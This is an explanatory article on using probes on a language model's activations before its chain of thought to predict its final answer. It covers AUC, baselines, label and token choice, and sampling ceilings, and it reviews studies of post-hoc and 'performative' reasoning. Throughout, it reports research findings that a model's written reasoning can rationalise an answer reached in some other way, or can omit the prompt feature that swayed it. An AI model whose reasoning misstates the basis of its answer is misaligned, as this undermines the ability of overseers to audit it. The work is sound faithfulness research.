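# Reading a language model's final answer from its activations before it reasons

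## What it means to read an answer before the reasoning

Language models often write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. To test whether this text describes how the model reached its answer, several groups have examined the model's internal state just before the reasoning begins. On some tasks, they can already predict the answer from that state.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests five small models on a set of questions, one of which is whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. It is plausible, because Mbappé is a soccer player and going in studs up means tackling with the sole of the boot facing the opponent. The prompt offers option (A) for implausible and option (B) for plausible, tells the model to write out its thinking before choosing, and ends with "Let's think step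 by step:". A typical reply would state that Mbappé is a soccer player, that going in studs up is part of soccer, and that the best answer is therefore (B).

At the final colon, the model has processed the whole question but has not yet written anything. A small classifier given only the model's activations at that colon can often predict which option the model will name a few sentences later. This prediction alone does not establish that the answer was already fixed, or that the sentences about soccer have no effect on it.

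### What the model has computed by the colon

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running total of what the layers have contributed. This running total is called the residual stream. Researchers call its value at one token, after one layer, the model's activations, or hidden state, at that point. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models examined in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), has 32 layers, and each vector has 2,560 entries.

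Layers also move information between tokens through a component called attention, which lets the vector at each token draw on the vectors at earlier tokens but not later ones. The vector at "Mbappe" can therefore draw on "Kylian" but not on "studs up", which comes afterwards. The colon is the last token of the prompt, so its vector can draw on the whole prompt. This last token is the pre-reasoning position, from which the model generates the first word of its reasoning.

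That first word will probably be the player's name. The model can choose a name without judging whether the sentence is plausible, so if that judgment can be read from the activations at the colon, the model has computed it before having to use it in its output.

Before a model writes any reasoning, the number of sequential steps it can compute is limited, because one pass through the layers has a fixed depth. A result that first appears at layer 20 can feed the layers above it, at the same token and at later ones, but it cannot go back down to layer 5. Writing gets around this limit because each written token enters the first layer as new input, and all the layers run again with access to the earlier activations. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists as the technique's first attraction that problems needing more steps can have more computation.

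The Mbappé question may not need the extra steps. A model has to recall the player's sport, recall which sport the phrase belongs to, and compare the two, which could plausibly fit into a single pass. A long sum is less likely to fit, because each step uses the result of the one before. We can therefore expect the same model to have an early answer on some questions and not on others.

### What a probe is, and what its score measures

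To build a probe, researchers run the model on a few hundred questions of the same kind and save the activations at the colon. The model then writes its reasoning and answer, and the researchers label each saved vector with that answer, whether or not it is correct. Next, they fit a small classifier that takes a vector and returns a number, higher for "plausible" and lower for "implausible". The simplest kind multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the products. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Finally, the researchers test the probe on questions they didn't use to fit it.

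The probe has to be small for its success to mean much. The activations at the colon depend only on the prompt, and a powerful enough classifier could in principle extract the question from them and work out the answer itself. Its success would then show only that the activations still contained the question. A weighted sum cannot do much computation, so when it succeeds, either the model's layers have already done most of the computation or the answer correlates with some simpler property of the question, which researchers have to check for separately. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Han and colleagues point out, a probe that does not train properly is no evidence that the information is missing.

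The usual score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a randomly chosen sentence that the model went on to call plausible than to a randomly chosen one that it went on to call implausible. Suppose a probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three plausible sentences, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two implausible ones. The probe ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe cannot raise its AUC by always favouring the more common answer, which is one reason researchers prefer the AUC to accuracy.

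On the sports questions, the probes of Cox and colleagues reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.96, depending on the model. AUC measures performance across the whole set of questions, so a probe with an AUC of 0.96 can still misjudge an individual one, such as the sentence about Mbappé.

Randomness in text generation also limits what a probe can predict. Cox and colleagues let their models pick each word with some randomness, as is common, so a second run on the same prompt could lead to different reasoning and perhaps to the other option. The vector at the colon would be the same both times, and so would the probe's score. At best, then, a probe at this position can show which option the model is more likely to choose on a given prompt.

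### Decodable, committed, rationalised

Suppose the probe gives the Mbappé sentence a high score and the model then answers (B). One could make three different claims about what happened, and people who discuss these results often confuse them.

- The answer was *decodable* if a probe could predict it from the activations at the colon.
- The model was *committed* if it would have answered (B) whatever reasoning it went on to write.
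- The reasoning is a *rationalisation* if it offers the facts about soccer as the ground for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

A probe can decode an answer that the model is not committed to. Suppose a researcher replaces the model's reasoning with "Mbappé is a basketball player. Going in studs up is part of soccer." A model that follows this text will switch to (A). The activations at the colon come before the reasoning, so they haven't changed, and the probe would still predict (B). Cox and colleagues ran a test of this kind. On a task about spotting anachronisms, their probes ranked the answers almost perfectly, but a misleading chain of thought overturned more than half of the answers in every model. They suggest that such answers form early "but [are] held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still overturn them.

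How much this counts against commitment depends on which chains of thought we consider. Without intervention, the model would probably never write that Mbappé plays basketball, and it might answer (B) after every chain of thought it is at all likely to produce. That is a weaker commitment than answering (B) whatever text is put in its reasoning, but it may matter more for ordinary use, since nobody normally tampers with the reasoning. Anyone who claims that a model "had already decided" should specify which kind of commitment they mean.

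Even without tampering, a probe may decode an answer that the model has not committed to. The probe finds information in the activations that the layers producing the output may not be using yet. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that when a probe can read an answer early in a chain of thought, the model might not give that answer if stopped there, and might favour a different one after further computation. In that paper's experiments, the answer the model favoured shifted considerably during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end.

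Suppose the model is fully committed to (B), so that no text can change its answer. The reasoning may still be accurate. By the colon, the model may have recalled that Mbappé plays soccer, recalled that "studs up" is a soccer phrase, and matched the two. If the chain of thought then gives the same two facts and the same match, it correctly explains the answer without having affected it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning produced after a conclusion is already guaranteed, and notes that such reasoning can still be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. The paper adds that there is no strong reason to expect reasoning to be faithful if it makes no difference to the answer.

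The same two sentences about soccer could follow a quite different computation. Perhaps Mbappé's name and the phrase "studs up" occur near each other often enough in the training data that the model treats the pair as familiar, without any step that involves the player's sport. Or perhaps an earlier line of the prompt hinted that the answer was (B), and that hint determined the model's answer. In either case, the reason given in the text played no part in producing the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure as generating plausible explanations backwards from a predetermined answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues) similarly contrasts a faithful depiction of the reasoning with a rationalisation of an answer that came from elsewhere, such as retrieval from memory.

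A probe could score the Mbappé sentence equally high in all of these cases, so its score cannot distinguish them. To tell whether the text misstates what the answer was based on, we need evidence of that basis, which predicting the answer does not provide.

The field's terminology adds to the confusion. Cox and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues define "post-hoc reasoning" by when the model became committed to its answer. Liu and colleagues use "post-hoc rationalisation" for the further claim that the model built its explanation backwards from the answer. Because the terms look interchangeable, a result that supports the first claim can easily be cited as evidence for the second.

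### How the question reached the activations

Doubts about chains of thought began with behavioural experiments. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out the feature of the prompt that swayed its answer. The same year, Lanham and colleagues found that models sometimes give the same answer when their reasoning is removed, though how often varies widely between tasks. Both results mattered for safety because written reasoning is much easier to audit than activations, but auditing it is of little use if it doesn't reflect what the model computed. In both studies, the researchers changed the text and observed the answer without looking at the model's activations.

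Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used probes and interventions to test whether a model doing multi-step arithmetic settles its answer before the chain of thought, which they call "Think-to-Talk", or during it, which they call "Talk-to-Think". In 2025, Kyle Cox studied a similar question for everyday judgements in an online post about a single model, Gemma 2 9B. Cox trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, then pushed the activations along the direction the probes had found to see whether the answer would change. Cox also wrote that an early prediction of the answer is harmless in itself, since the reasoning might lead to the same answer independently, but that it is a concern if the early answer influences the final one. Later work has kept this distinction.

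Cox used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, which was trained to follow requests and reasons in text when the prompt asks it to. The 2026 paper by Cox and colleagues extended the work to five instruction-tuned models. By then, many of the strongest systems were reasoning models, a type that dates from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Developers train these by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Results from one type may not carry over to the other, because this training rewards chains of thought that lead to good answers, so a reasoning model's answer may depend more on the text it writes first.

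Other 2026 papers studied reasoning models directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) probed two of them before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would call an external tool, rather than what it would answer. The AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, throughout their reasoning. On questions that mainly required recall, probes could read the final answer long before a second model could infer it from the text. The researchers call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing out deliberation after it has become strongly confident. On hard graduate-level science questions, the gap was much smaller, and the answer became readable gradually as the reasoning went on.

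These results fit a view that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell gave in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that writing out the reasoning improves the answers but the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model. In the newest work, from November 2026, Han and colleagues are more cautious about the probes. They report that, on a synthetic reasoning task, a probe placed just before the model named a wrong candidate could predict that name far better than it could predict the final answer. In a different setting, with another model and another kind of probe, the final answer was easier to predict than the wrong candidate. They conclude that even when a probe predicts the final answer well, this alone does not establish when the model commits to it.

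## Choosing what to predict, where to read it and what to compare it with

Two probes with the same AUC can support very different conclusions, depending on which label the researchers trained each probe to predict, at which token they read the activations, and how well a classifier could have done without those activations.

### Predicting an answer and predicting success

Suppose the model reasons about the Mbappé sentence and wrongly answers "implausible". A researcher could label this example "implausible" (the model's final answer), "plausible" (the correct answer) or "wrong" (whether the model succeeded). Only a probe trained on the first kind of label directly tests whether the model has an answer before it reasons. Cox and colleagues trained their probes this way. They shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so they converted each letter to its meaning and had the probes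 predict "plausible" rather than "(B)".

Correct answers are easier to use as labels than the model's own answers, since they usually come with the dataset. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) takes some labels from the source dataset and others from what the model wrote. When a model is usually right, the two sets of labels are nearly the same. Gemma 2 9B got 89% of the sports questions right after reasoning, so a probe that always gave the correct answer would match the model's answer 89% of the time. Only the 11% of questions that the model got wrong can show whether a probe predicts the model's answer or the correct one.

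A probe for the correct answer can find information that the model fails to use. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model had to judge how a piece of diagnostic evidence bears on a causal question. A probe on its activations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.659, while choosing the option the model scored highest reached only 0.434.

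Predicting whether the model will be right is different from predicting its answer. Suppose a model answers "plausible" to half the questions and is right 80% of the time whichever answer it gives. Knowing that it will get a certain question right then doesn't help us predict which answer it will give. Success also depends on difficulty, so a probe that predicts success may be detecting only how hard the question is.

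In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer correctly, in a setting close to ours. They told Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to reason step by step through three sets of maths problems, and trained a small neural network on the activations at the last prompt token. They balanced the data so that half of the model's answers were correct, which makes guessing 50% accurate. On 1,000 unseen problems per set, the network was 60% to 76.4% accurate.

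For comparison, they gave the prompt's text to BERT, an older and smaller language model that researchers often use to classify text. Its accuracy was between 53.5% and 69.1%. Predictions from the activations were more accurate for every model and dataset, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

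Their highest score, 76.4%, was for Llama on maths olympiad problems. Of the olympiad problems that Llama solved with step-by-step reasoning, it failed on about three quarters without that reasoning. The network therefore probably wasn't detecting a finished answer on most of these problems. Afzal and colleagues say early activations might also encode the final answer, but they leave the question open.

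*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that difficulty is part of what such probes find. The study trained linear probes on activations from before generation, using competition problems with results from both students and the models. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

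They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with adjustable effort, on several maths benchmarks. As effort went from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUC for predicting success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Perhaps the outcome depends more on the written reasoning when there is more of it. However, a non-linear probe still reached an AUC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the signal may have become harder for a linear probe to read.

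*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) studied recall instead. Six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered trivia questions without being prompted to reason first. A linear probe at the question's last token predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83. The same probe also worked on questions about which country a city is in (0.73 to 0.88), but did little or no better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (0.50 to 0.60). Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and the probe gave those questions its lowest scores. The researchers therefore suggest that the probe measures something like confidence.

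Predicting confidence and difficulty is useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send problems to a cheap model when it would probably solve them, which cut costs by about 70% on one benchmark at the same accuracy. But to claim an early answer, we need to predict which answer the model will give, while routing only requires predicting whether it will succeed.

### Which token to read

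The last prompt token is the only one of the usual choices that comes strictly before the reasoning. In a chat model, it often belongs to the template that the software wraps around the user's message, rather than to the question. The template ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and for DeepSeek-R1 models it also includes the marker that opens the reasoning. All of these tokens are part of the prompt because the model didn't generate them. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried each one and kept whichever worked best on validation data separate from the final test data.

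A few tokens into its reasoning, a model has already made some choices. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, read activations at several positions, including the first five tokens of the reasoning. If a model happens to open with "Actually, no", the activations at the next word can depend on those two words, and a probe there may be reading a decision that the model made by sampling them. This matters less if the model always opens its reasoning the same way.

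The risk grows as the probe moves further into the response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes placed 48 tokens into the response, in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Of 530 test responses, 118 had already stated an answer by then. With those removed, a probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.758 for predicting whether the eventual answer would be correct. Features of the question did about as well when comparing responses to different questions, but the activations still helped to distinguish a right from a wrong response to the same question. A probe at the last prompt token cannot do this, because the activations there are identical for both responses.

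*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reads the activations after the first full step of reasoning. Predicting success from them gave an AUC of 0.787, compared with about 0.59 for a classifier given only the words of that step. This is good evidence that the activations contain information a simple classifier can't get from the text. But it isn't evidence about the model's state before reasoning, because the model may already have made a mistake in that first step that leads to a wrong answer.

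Other probes combine activations from many positions. The one in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* pools them across a sequence of tokens that can include both the prompt and the reasoning. Pooling may suit a monitor meant to catch bad outputs, but a high score from pooled activations doesn't show when the answer became readable.

### What the last prompt token can and cannot reveal

Reading the last prompt token avoids these problems, but it has limits of its own, because the activations there depend only on the prompt. Call the prompt Q, the vector h and the final answer A. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, then gives

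I(A; h) ≤ I(A; Q)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, processing the prompt can lose information about the answer but can't add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to probes. They showed that a model's representations of a sentence contain no more information about a label than the sentence does, and exactly as much if different sentences always get different representations.

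The claim that "the activations contain information about the answer" is weak, because the prompt and the model's weights already fix the probability of every possible answer. Anyone with enough computing time could work out those probabilities by running the model, even for a long sum that the model can't do without writing out the steps. A probe can show something stronger, that the answer has become *easy* to read from the activations.

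*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise. In one of its examples, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with a label as the plain text has, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but the plain text is far more useful to any realistic reader. The paper defines usable information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is how much better the family's best predictor of the label does with the input than the family's best predictor does without it.

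They score a prediction by its surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose "plausible" and "implausible" are equally common. Without any input, the best prediction is 0.5 each time, and the surprise is 1 bit. If a linear classifier on the activations always gives probability 0.9 to the answer that occurs, the surprise falls to 0.15 bits, so the activations provide 0.85 bits of usable information. If the best linear classifier on word counts gives 0.6, the surprise is 0.74 bits, so the word counts provide 0.26 bits.

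This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that computing features creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. In the example, the model's layers have turned the question into a form that lets a weighted sum produce the answer.

Randomness in the model's answers also limits the probe's accuracy, because the probe has to make the same guess on every run of a prompt, even if the model's answer varies. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question. A probe that guesses "yes" is right with probability p, and one that guesses "no" is right with probability 1 − p, so the best possible accuracy on that question is max(p, 1 − p). Averaging this value over all the questions gives the maximum accuracy for the whole set.

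If three questions have p = 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the best possible accuracies are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.8. No probe at this position can beat that average over many runs, however much data or computation it gets.

In this example, always guessing "yes" would also score 0.8, since "yes" is at least as likely as "no" on every question, so accuracy could not distinguish the best possible probe from a constant guess. If the second question had p = 0.1 instead, the ceiling would still be 0.8, but the constant guess would score 0.53. AUC is more informative in the original example, where a constant guess scores 0.5 and the best possible probe scores about 0.85.

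Researchers can remove this limit by having the model always choose its most probable next word, a setting called temperature zero. The prompt then determines the answer, so the ceiling is 1. Afzal and colleagues and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues both did this. But people often use models with some randomness, and a model's output at temperature zero may not represent what it usually does.

The alternative is to estimate p by sampling many answers per question. A few samples aren't enough, because they make the question look more predictable than it is. If p is really 0.5, the more common answer among five samples will make up 69% of them on average.

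Cox and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Their near-perfect AUCs on the anachronism task imply that the models' answers to it hardly vary between runs, because otherwise no probe could have ranked them so well. Their lowest AUC on the sports task, 0.81 for the smallest Qwen model, could mean either that the model's answers vary between runs or that they are hard to read from the activations. Repeated sampling would help to tell which.

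### What to compare the score with

If a model answers "plausible" to 80% of the questions, always guessing "plausible" predicts its answer with 80% accuracy without using the activations. The first baseline for a probe is therefore the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which should be reported beside any accuracy figure.

Because the prompt contains all the information that the activations do, researchers should also train the same kind of classifier on the question's text. The features can be simple; Lugoloobi and colleagues tried question length and TF-IDF word counts, which give more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Their linear probes usually predicted success better, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths, question length alone had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe.

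The wording of a text can explain some probes' high accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined four published studies of probes. In one, probes on a chat model's activations identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Wording accounts for this result, since a classifier that saw only short runs of words from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. It doesn't account for the result of another study, which trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Garg trained a text classifier on that study's statements about which number is larger or smaller, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations. It scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the published probes reached 0.97.

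Garg proposes reporting a probe's score as a fraction of the available range:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score from simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. For sampled answers, the ceiling for accuracy can be the average of max(p, 1 − p). If the ceiling is 0.8 and the text classifier scores 0.65, a probe that scores 0.75 has covered two thirds of the range between them. If we ignored the randomness and set the ceiling at 1, that figure would be 29%, and the probe would seem much weaker than it is.

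A text classifier and a probe might each get 75% right but on different questions, so comparing their scores can miss information that the activations add. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this by training one classifier on the baseline features alone and another on those features plus the activations. Any improvement in the second classifier must come from information that the baseline features did not supply in usable form.

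A stricter comparison uses another model's activations for the same question. A bag of words captures little of a question's meaning, so a probe may beat it only because the probed model's activations encode that meaning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) from an OpenAI model. On trivia, these classifiers predicted whether the tested models would answer correctly better than classifiers trained on the models' own activations in five of six cases. On questions from other datasets, they usually did worse than the classifiers trained on the models' own activations. Most of the signal on trivia could therefore have come from the question, but the better transfer suggests that the models' own activations also contain more general information about which questions they can answer.

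This comparison needs care when the probe predicts the final answer. Two competent models will both compute that the Mbappé sentence is plausible, so either model's activations could predict the other's answer. That wouldn't show that the first model had failed to compute the answer itself. The comparison is informative on questions where the two models disagree. If a model's own activations predict its answers to those questions and the other model's activations don't, the probe has found something specific to that model.

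Finally, researchers can ask the model to answer at once, without reasoning, and check how often this direct answer matches the final one. Xu, Yu and colleagues compared accuracies on 12 tasks. For Qwen3-32B, their probes on the first five reasoning tokens were less accurate than the direct answer on almost all of them. A weak probe score therefore doesn't show that the model needs its reasoning. On the diagnostic-evidence task above, however, the probe was right more often than the model's own choice.

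The model's direct answers and its answers after reasoning have to be compared question by question, because similar accuracy doesn't show that they agree. Gemma 2 9B was right on 87.4% of the anachronism questions without reasoning and on 87.8% with it, but if the errors fell on different questions, the two sets of answers could disagree on almost a quarter of the questions. Asking the model to answer at once also changes the prompt, and therefore the activations, so the direct answer is only an approximate guide to what the model had computed when it was about to reason.

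### A checklist for reading a probe result

- **Label:** the model's own final answer, with results shown separately for the questions it got wrong.
- **Position:** the last prompt token, or a later token with a check on what the text had already revealed.
- **Randomness:** temperature zero, or enough samples per question to estimate the ceiling.
- **Simple baselines:** the most common label, and the same classifier on the question's text.
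- **Another model:** a classifier on its activations, especially where the two models' answers differ.
- **Direct answer:** how often it matches the final answer, question by question.

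## Training the probe and reading its score

After choosing a label and a token, researchers turn a few hundred saved vectors into a probe. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso did this by subtracting one average vector from another. Their paper first appeared in March 2026 as *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. They concluded in the abstract that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before writing any reasoning. In the revised version, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, they are more cautious and acknowledge that contrary reasoning can overturn an early answer. ICML 2026 lists the paper under the first title and abstract.

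### The difference-of-means probe

The researchers take the training questions' vectors at the colon, after a given layer, and sort them into two groups according to whether the model went on to answer "yes" or "no". On the sports questions, "yes" means plausible. Averaging the vectors in each group gives two means, μ_yes and μ_no, and the probe is the difference between them:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

This vector points from the average "no" question towards the average "yes" question. Anything all the prompts share, such as the instruction to think step by step, contributes about equally to both means, so it mostly cancels out. The option letters should mostly cancel out too, because they were shuffled.

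To score a new question, they take the cosine similarity between its vector x and the probe:

s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

Here x · w is the sum of the entries of x weighted by the entries of w, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when x points more in the "yes" direction. Dividing by the lengths keeps a vector from getting an extreme score just because its entries are large.

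We can do the whole calculation by hand if we pretend that activations have two entries instead of thousands. The numbers below are invented.

| Question | Activations at the colon | Model's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (3, 5) | yes |
| Training 2 | (5, 7) | yes |
| Training 3 | (1, 6) | no |
| Training 4 | (1, 8) | no |
| Test 1 | (4, 5) | yes |
| Test 2 | (2, 5) | no |

The mean of the "yes" training vectors is (4, 6) and the mean of the "no" vectors is (1, 7), so w = (3, −1), which has length √10, or about 3.16.

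- For test question 1, x · w = 4 × 3 + 5 × (−1) = 7. The length of x is √41, or about 6.40, so the score is 7 / (6.40 × 3.16) = 0.35.
- For test question 2, x · w = 2 × 3 + 5 × (−1) = 1. The length of x is √29, or about 5.39, so the score is 1 / (5.39 × 3.16) = 0.06.

The "yes" question scored higher than the "no" question, and that is the only pair to compare, so the AUC is 1. An AUC from two test questions is almost meaningless, but a test set with 250 questions of each kind has 62,500 pairs.

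Both scores in the example are positive, so if we treated every score above zero as a "yes", we would get only one of the two questions right. The AUC is still perfect because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on where we divide "yes" from "no".

A common alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probe's predictions fit the training labels. When vectors have more entries than there are training examples, as they do here, logistic regression can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore have to constrain it, typically by penalizing large weights, and choose how strong the penalty should be, whereas the difference of means has no such setting.

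A difference-of-means probe ignores how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose one entry of the activation vector differs by 3 between the two means but varies by 20 from question to question, while another differs by only 1 and hardly varies at all. The probe gives the first entry three times the weight of the second, although the second is much better for telling the groups apart. Some methods also estimate the spread within each group, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does. Another linear probe might therefore do better when a difference-of-means probe has a low AUC.

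### Five models and four tasks

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Besides the sports questions, there were three other yes/no tasks:

- **Anachronisms:** whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as a man using an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima.
- **Social norms:** whether an action is appropriate, such as "keeping things clean".
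- **Logical deduction:** whether a statement follows from a description, such as whether the black book is leftmost, given two clues about the order of three books.

Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning that followed a consistent pattern. For each task, the researchers used 500 questions to build the probe and 500 to test it. They also measured the models' accuracy without reasoning by removing the reasoning from the worked examples and telling the models to give only their answers.

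The table gives the AUC of the best probe for each model and task. The number in brackets is the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, when it reasoned before answering.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) | 0.688 (−0.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) | 0.878 (+24.2) |
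| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) | 0.707 (+3.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) | 0.690 (+10.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) | 0.778 (+10.2) |
| Average | 0.996 (+1.2) | 0.996 (−0.2) | 0.910 (+9.4) | 0.748 (+9.7) |

Cox and colleagues observe that probes tend to do worse on tasks where reasoning helps more. They infer that on logical deduction, the models work out the answer while writing. The averages fit the trend, since the two tasks with almost perfect probes are also the two where reasoning hardly helps. But reasoning helps about as much on sports as on logical deduction, and the probes do much better on sports.

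Within logical deduction, the pattern is closer to the reverse. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The smaller model was right about 62% of the time with or without reasoning. It may often have been guessing, in which case its answers may have varied too much between runs for any probe to predict them well. Gemma 2 9B was right 89.6% of the time after reasoning, so even a partial early signal of the correct answer would help predict the model's answer. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model needs its reasoning or that it can't do the task.

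Another complication is that reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on anachronisms from 75.2% to 87.0%. If the model gave a readable answer every time, its answers with and without reasoning must have differed on at least 11.8% of the questions. Yet the probe, which saw none of the reasoning, ranked the final answers almost perfectly. Perhaps the worked examples with reasoning led the model to compute more before the colon than it did when told to answer directly. Or perhaps the model could already rank sentences by how anachronistic they were, but its cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place when it answered directly. As in the hand calculation, a misplaced cutoff wouldn't affect AUC.

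The researchers also tried the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. Probe AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other three tasks. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. Steering also barely changed this model's answers.

The drop on social norms is the most surprising, because even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUC of 0.993 there. GPT-OSS 20B probably doesn't need a long chain of thought to judge whether keeping things clean is appropriate. It may be able to make the judgement early but only do so later, or it may store the judgement somewhere this probe doesn't read. With only one reasoning model, we also can't separate the effect of its training from the effects of its other differences from Gemma and Qwen.

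### Choosing the layer

Each layer produces its own vector at the colon, so each layer gives a different probe. Cox and colleagues computed the AUC on the test questions for every layer and reported the highest. They describe no separate validation set for choosing the layer. Choosing it by its test score makes the reported scores somewhat too high, because the chosen layer scored highest partly by chance.

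Suppose the probe at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers has a true AUC of 0.70, and the test set has 250 questions of each kind. Each measured AUC would then have a standard error of about 0.023. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 42 measured AUCs would average about 0.75.

The real inflation is probably smaller, because the layers are tested on the same questions and neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so their probes make similar errors. Choosing the best layer therefore can't explain the near-perfect scores on anachronisms and social norms, or the gap between those tasks and logical deduction. But we shouldn't draw conclusions from the differences between 0.688, 0.690 and 0.707. Choosing the best layer would be a bigger problem for a claim that a weak signal exists, since the best of 42 independent probes with no real signal would average about 0.56.

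Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared types of probe on more than 100 datasets. They chose the best method for each dataset by its AUC on validation data, then reported that method's AUC on test data. They warn that trying many probes and keeping the one with the best test score can make a useless method look like an improvement. Cox and colleagues could easily avoid the problem too by setting aside 100 of the 500 training questions, choosing the layer on those, and using the test questions only once.

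### Reading many tokens at once

A difference-of-means probe at the colon misses anything the model has stored only at other tokens. The simplest remedy is to score every token and average the scores, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls mean pooling. But if only a few tokens carry information about the answer, the other tokens' scores dilute theirs in the average.

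An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two vectors, q and v. For each token t, the product v · xₜ measures how strongly the token's activations point to "yes", and q · xₜ determines how much that measurement counts:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

The weights aₜ are all positive and add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have v · x values of −1, 0.5 and 2, a plain average would give 0.5. If their q · x values are 0, 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the score is 1.52 because the probe has learned to rely mostly on the third token.

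Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this attention probe for a fairer test of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When probes on these features and ordinary probes both used only the last token, the sparse-autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. When only the sparse-autoencoder probes could use every token, they did better on 19.6%. Giving the ordinary probes attention pooling, so that they could use every token too, cut this to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens, and the same may be true when an attention probe beats a last-token probe.

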